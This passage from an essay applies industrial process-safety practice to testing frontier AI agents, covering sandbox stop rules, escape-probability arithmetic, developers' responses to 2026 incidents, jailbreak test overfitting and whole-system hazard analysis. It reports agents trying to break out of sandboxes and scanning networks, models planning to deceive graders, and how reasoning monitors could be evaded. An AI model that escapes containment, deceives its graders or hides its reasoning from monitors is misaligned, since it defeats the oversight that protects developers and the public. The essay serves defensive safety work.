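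The numbers are illustrative, but the stop conditions can make a large difference. In the earlier example, one run in 100 tried to break out and the sandbox stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, so the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs was about 9.5%.

Now suppose the monitor notices nine attempts in ten, and the first one it notices ends the evaluation. Each attempt then has a 0.01 chance of escaping and a 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 chance of being stopped and noticed. Otherwise, the sandbox stops it unnoticed and testing continues. The chance of an escape before the evaluation ends is about:

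0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.891) ≈ 1.1%

This assumes the runs happen one at a time. If hundreds of agents work at once, several could try to escape before anyone reacts, so the permit should also limit how many run together.

The stop rule's drawback is that it would end an evaluation with these figures after about 110 runs on average. A tester under pressure to finish would be tempted to relax it, much as Bayer's operators bypassed an interlock that their heater couldn't satisfy. The better response is to find out why the model keeps trying to leave. Removing impossible tasks might help, since OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved.

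This permit would have stopped OpenAI's run automatically on 27 June when the agents began scanning the network, without a decision from the on-call staff. In Anthropic's case, the containment test should have shown that the machines were online. UK AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so it would have needed a different permit. That permit could have allowed only a short list of addresses or required a person to approve every message to the outside world, but either rule would have made the test less realistic.

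### What has changed since the summer

OpenAI published its plan of action in August. Its sections headed "Changes made" list both finished work and work in progress, so the wording of each item matters.

OpenAI says it already requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, with technical controls that block its direct and indirect access to the live internet. It also says it has extended its monitoring of written reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, who may end an experiment.

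Other parts were unfinished in August. OpenAI was still restricting outbound connections across its research clusters, replacing or isolating shared services, and installing more sensors. It was developing a tool that could halt every evaluation of a given type, and another that would end an evaluation if nobody answered an alert. It also had not decided who determines when to pause an activity and who approves restarting it.

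The unfinished tools matter because the current process still depends on people acting quickly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour even if everyone met these targets. That is much shorter than the week that followed the June alert, but long enough for an agent to try thousands of commands.

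The Indian Express reported in early August that Anthropic paused the affected evaluations while it added safeguards. A pause, like a plant shutdown, removes the immediate hazard, but what someone checks before the restart matters more.

UK AISI has reported the clearest sequence of pausing, repairing and restarting. After its incident, it suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while evaluations run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made all three changes. The institute called this the first phase and said it could resume most, but not all, of its evaluations.

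These are the organisations' own accounts. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements, but the plan went through OpenAI's own safety governance. A plant inspector would also want to see a test of the finished protections by someone who did not build them.

Governments have since published advice for other testers. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency led new voluntary guidance in October on securing sandboxes during model tests. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the same month, is also not intended to impose requirements, although the institute hopes shared practice could later inform formal standards.

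Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, followed in November with *Securing AI testing environments*. It is written mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of models with reduced or disabled safeguards. It recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, rehearsing emergency shutdowns, and analysing beforehand how agents might misuse their tools and network access. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to contain the risk. The guidance is close to an industrial bypass procedure, but developers are not required to follow it.

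### When the test no longer finds the fault

A technician can test a shut-off valve the same way every year, because the valve doesn't change in response to the test. A provider that repeats the same jailbreak test will learn less each time. Suppose 200 jailbreak methods work against a model and the test contains 20 of them. The developer trains the model until all 20 fail, and the next test gives a perfect score even though 180 methods still work.

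A provider can delay this by keeping some tests secret from the team that trains the safeguard, and by paying outsiders to look for new attacks. IEC 62443, a series of industrial security standards that Elliott summarises, rates defences by what they can resist, from accidental misuse to highly motivated attackers with extensive resources and specialist knowledge. Such a rating suits a classifier better than a failure probability does, but it can become outdated when someone turns an expert's method into a free tool.

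Models can also make a test less informative. OpenAI found that when its models planned to deceive the software that graded them, they were highly explicit about it in their written reasoning, which makes such plans easier to catch. The company intends to expand training that discourages misaligned behaviour. If that training penalised the written reasoning rather than the behaviour, a model might learn to carry out its plans without writing them down. OpenAI doesn't report that this has happened. Developers could guard against it by keeping some monitors out of the training process and testing them with staged cases.

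Even a good test can miss a hazard that is part of the design. On 7 July, UK AISI published an exercise that used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Later that month, its agents acted against real people through internet access the institute had given them. A search for misconfigurations would not have flagged that access, because it was deliberate. Similarly, a proof test in a plant confirms that the trip acts at its set pressure, but only a hazard review can find that the set pressure is wrong.

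### After the download

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights isn't bound by a permit, and can skip the analysis, ignore the expiry date and switch off the log. The standard leaves it to safety planning and national regulation to determine who must carry out its requirements. A government could therefore impose these duties on companies that run open-weight models, which would reach a hospital or a bank but probably not a criminal with a private server.

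Open weights also limit how long the rules for hosted models can keep an ability out of reach. In mid-2026, UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays near six months, strict control of a hosted model's hacking ability gives defenders about that long to fix their software before others can download a similar model. AISI compared only cyber skills, and the gap could differ for biology or widen again.

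The developer's best opportunity comes before release, when it can still remove a hazard or keep the weights private. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps, but not permanently. In October, the institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". IEC 61511 covers a safety system from design to decommissioning, but a downloaded model can't be decommissioned, because nobody can take every copy out of service.

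### Assuring the guard or the whole system

The rules work best for separate safeguards, which supports Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to put a simple, checkable guard around an AI system instead of trying to prove the system itself safe. An assessor can assure a network barrier just by showing that no traffic can cross it, whatever the model does, while assuring the model would require accounting for everything it might do. The developer can also retrain the model without reassessing the barrier, provided the barrier doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

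In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe draws on engineer Nancy Leveson's studies of accidents in software-controlled systems. He argues that a hazard analysis has to cover users and institutions as well as technical components, because safety depends on how they all interact. National cyber security agencies have since taken a similar position in joint guidance on AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. They recommend "system-theoretic approaches" and warn that technical weaknesses and gaps in accountability can combine unpredictably.

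The incidents of 2026 mostly support Dobbe. UK AISI's sandboxes held, and its agents used the access they had been given. Anthropic's machines were online because two companies misunderstood each other. An assessor certifying each component in those tests could have found nothing broken. At OpenAI, the package service failed, but the leaders responsible for incident response also didn't know that separate runs were exchanging messages through it.

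But analysing the whole system doesn't stop an agent, so someone still has to decide what a barrier must block, build it and test it. The analysis should come first, because it shows where the barriers belong and which people and shared services could provide a way around them. An engineer who studied only the pipeline's shut-off valve might never notice the small bypass line running past it.
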